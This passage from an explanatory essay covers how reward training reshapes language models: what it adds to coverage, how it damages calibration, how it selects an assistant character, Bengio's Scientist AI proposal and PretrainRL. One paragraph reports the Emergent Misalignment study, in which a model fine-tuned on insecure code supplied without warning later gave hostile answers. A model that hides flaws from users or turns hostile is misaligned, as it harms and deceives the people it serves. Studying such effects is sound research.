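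Cai and colleagues raised coverage at 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, but in each of three rounds they first fine-tuned the model on about 20 worked solutions from a teacher. Yue and colleagues likewise found wider coverage in a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In both cases, new solutions came from text by a more capable writer.

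*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) makes a stronger case for rewards. Its starting model, an already post-trained version of Qwen3-4B, produced no complete solution in 128 tries per problem on one family of artificial puzzles. After reward training in stages, the model solved every test puzzle. This result is hard to describe as a small change in how often the model gives each answer, although the puzzles shared a structure that the model could learn step by step.

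The effect of training with rewards seems to depend largely on what the model has already learned. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems of known difficulty. On problems like those in pretraining, with 2 to 10 operations, rewards improved first-try accuracy but not coverage at 128 tries. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had learned, improved both. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that rewards also widened coverage at 32 tries when applied directly to a partly pretrained model. When the model was first fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, the fine-tuning widened coverage and the rewards then narrowed it slightly.

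Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reward training taught a model when to use methods it had already learned, but none of their models developed a new one. They invented arithmetic puzzles that a model can solve forwards, from the starting number, or backwards, from the result. A small Qwen model trained only on forward solutions got stuck at about 60% accuracy on longer puzzles, and one trained only on backward solutions at about 50%. A third, trained on both, at first chose between them at random. After reward training, it matched the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy rose above 95%.

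Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes to settle the dispute by measuring, before training, whether the base model can produce a complete solution within a feasible number of tries and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, rewards should mainly improve reliability. If it can do each step but never combines them, rewards may teach the combination. If it can't do one of the steps, it needs other training first. In tests on three small models, some could perform every step but didn't improve with reward training, because they never sampled a full solution. Reward training worked once they were given a few examples of combined steps.

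This account is better than either slogan. It is still unclear where the strongest systems stand, because the models compared have at most 35 billion parameters and many of the experiments used short runs or artificial problems. Outsiders usually can't run the test on a leading commercial system because they don't have access to its base version.

### Calibration under a reward

Pretraining favours honest probabilities because they lower the loss. A reward of 1 for a correct answer doesn't have this property, even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose that, on a large group of questions, a base model gives its first answer 80% and its second 20%, and that each is right that often. The model has no way to tell the questions apart. The average reward is then 0.8 for the first answer and 0.2 for the second. With β at 0.5, the new probability of the first answer is

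0.8 · e^1.6 / (0.8 · e^1.6 + 0.2 · e^0.4) = 0.93

but that answer is still right only 80% of the time. As β approaches zero, the model's confidence approaches 100%. Sampled answers do become more accurate, rising from 68% to 76% in this example, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will see an improvement.

Measurements fit the calculation. OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration worsened during post-training, and Nakkiran and colleagues report that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration they had found in base models. A user of such a model can't treat how often it gives the same answer as the probability that the answer is correct.

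Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration. Rewarding only right answers gives a model no incentive to stay calibrated, but if training scores the probabilities the model states, honest estimates can receive the highest reward. The study of scientific hypotheses improved calibration this way.

### An assistant as one of many characters

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by many kinds of writers. On one account, post-training selects one kind of character from among them, a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and makes the model play it by default. This extends Shanahan and colleagues' idea that a chatbot plays a role, except that training sets the role instead of an opening description.

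The reward formula shows how selection could work. Suppose a base model is equally likely to write as one of the atlas writers, who always put Canberra, or one of the forum posters, who put it 60% of the time. A reward of 1 for Canberra with β at 0.5 gives a weight of 3.69 to an atlas writer naming Canberra, 2.22 to a forum poster naming Canberra and 0.20 to a forum poster naming Sydney. These weights raise the atlas writer's share from 50% to 60%. If the model carries this preference over to other subjects, it will become more accurate on questions that the training did not include.

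Joshi and colleagues saw this kind of transfer when they trained Alpaca on truthful answers. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, reports a more striking case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to programming. This didn't happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but only the first kind of example implied a malicious writer.

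The opening words of an answer may also cue a particular character or style. Zhang and colleagues' reward-trained model began its AIME solutions with "Alright". When they forced the base model to begin with that word, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reward training. A single word can't add mathematical ability, so the base model must already have had a better way of working that the word made more likely. Choices later in the solution accounted for more of the gain, and rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce it.

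The selection of a character from the corpus is a plausible account of how behaviour spreads from a few examples, but it is harder to predict which character a given set of examples will select. The account also fits less well when rewards teach a combination of steps that no writer had shown, because an assistant that began as a character from the corpus can then acquire skills the character never had.

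### Whether "next-token predictor" still fits

Astral Codex Ten recounts a dispute over calling AIs next-token predictors. The journalist Kelsey Piper had argued that they are more than that, partly because they are also fine-tuned and trained on human feedback. Her commenters replied that these are extra layers on a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction.

The commenters have a good case if the name describes how the system works. A post-trained model still writes by sampling one token at a time, and much of its knowledge comes from pretraining. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when the base model wrote 96% of the tokens, the result was nearly as accurate as the trained model's.

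Piper is right if the name describes an aim. A base model's probability of 0.8 for Canberra is a forecast that 80% of writers put Canberra, and counting their sentences can show it to be wrong. After reward training, the model's probability of 0.97 depends on the old forecast, the reward and the value chosen for β, and it isn't a forecast of any text. Fine-tuning on chosen answers lies between the two, because its probabilities are still forecasts of what some group of people would write.

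"Next-token prediction" still describes how an assistant produces text after this training, but it is a misleading name for the training objective. If developers rewarded correct answers, the fact that the assistant predicts text doesn't show that it ignores correctness. But rewards for correct answers in mathematics don't show that it aims at truth on subjects where nobody checked its answers.

### Scientist AI: what people write and what is so

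After training with rewards for correct answers, the model still has a single set of probabilities, but they describe what earns a reward rather than what writers would write. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would keep claims about writers separate from claims about the world. It would have no goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

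For such a system, a sentence in a document is evidence that someone wrote it, and whether the sentence is true is a separate latent variable. In the Australian example, suppose the system starts out considering Canberra and Sydney equally likely to be the capital, and assumes that each writer independently names the true capital 80% of the time. After reading 80 sentences with Canberra and 20 with Sydney, it should favour Canberra by odds of 4⁶⁰ to 1. It can then be almost certain that Canberra is the capital and still give a 20% probability that the next writer will name Sydney, and next-token prediction requires it to output only that probability.

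The difficulty is that a theory in which the capital is Sydney and writers are wrong 80% of the time fits the 100 sentences equally well. The system can reject that theory only if it starts with the assumption that writers are usually right, or has other evidence, such as government records or a map. The assumption that writers are independent also matters, because 20 people who copied one mistaken website don't provide 20 independent pieces of evidence. Separating truth from text lets the system use such knowledge, but the knowledge has to come from elsewhere.

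Weighing every theory of the world exactly is also impossible, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computation. Their paper sets out a research plan and doesn't report a trained Scientist AI, so it doesn't measure whether such a system would state fewer falsehoods than an ordinary language model. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

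### Factual training on a base model

The method of Liu and colleagues, PretrainRL, is much less ambitious, but they have built and tested it. To stop common answers from crowding out rare ones, as in their example of the red shoes, their training pushes down popular false answers while it teaches the true one:

1. Ask the model many questions of one type and collect the answers it gives most often.
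2. For each question, draw five false answers from the 20 most frequent and pair each with the true answer.
3. Train on these pairs with a preference loss, and add the ordinary next-token loss on the true statement.

The preference loss is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the reward formula in reverse, treating β times the logarithm of π(y)/p(y) as the reward of answer y, so it needs no separate reward model. If o is the true answer and f the false one, the loss is

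−log σ( β log [π(o)/p(o)] − β log [π(f)/p(f)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls when the true answer gains on the false one, even if both become less likely. For example, suppose the true answer drops from 0.01 to 0.005 while the false one drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The true answer has gained by a factor of five relative to the false one, but the model is now half as likely to give it. The added next-token loss is there to prevent this.

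On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known people, places and works, both losses together did better than either alone for the base version of Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 13.1% |
| Preference loss only | 9.7% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% |
| Both | 37.7% |

The combined method raised the larger Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 19.4% to 63.4%. The smaller model's scores on other tasks fell, from 83.6% to 81.0% on school mathematics and from 71.8% to 66.1% on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

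These figures probably reflect memory more than general truthfulness, because Liu and colleagues repeated the PopQA questions three times in training and describe no separate test questions. They applied the method, despite its name, to base models that had already been pretrained, so they haven't shown what it would do early in pretraining. The comparison still has some value, because next-token training on the same facts brought a smaller gain than training that also suppressed the popular errors.

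The answers treated as true came from Wikidata, a public database. If an entry were wrong, the method would teach the model the error and make the correct answer less likely if it was among the model's usual guesses, much as the mistaken grader did with Sydney.
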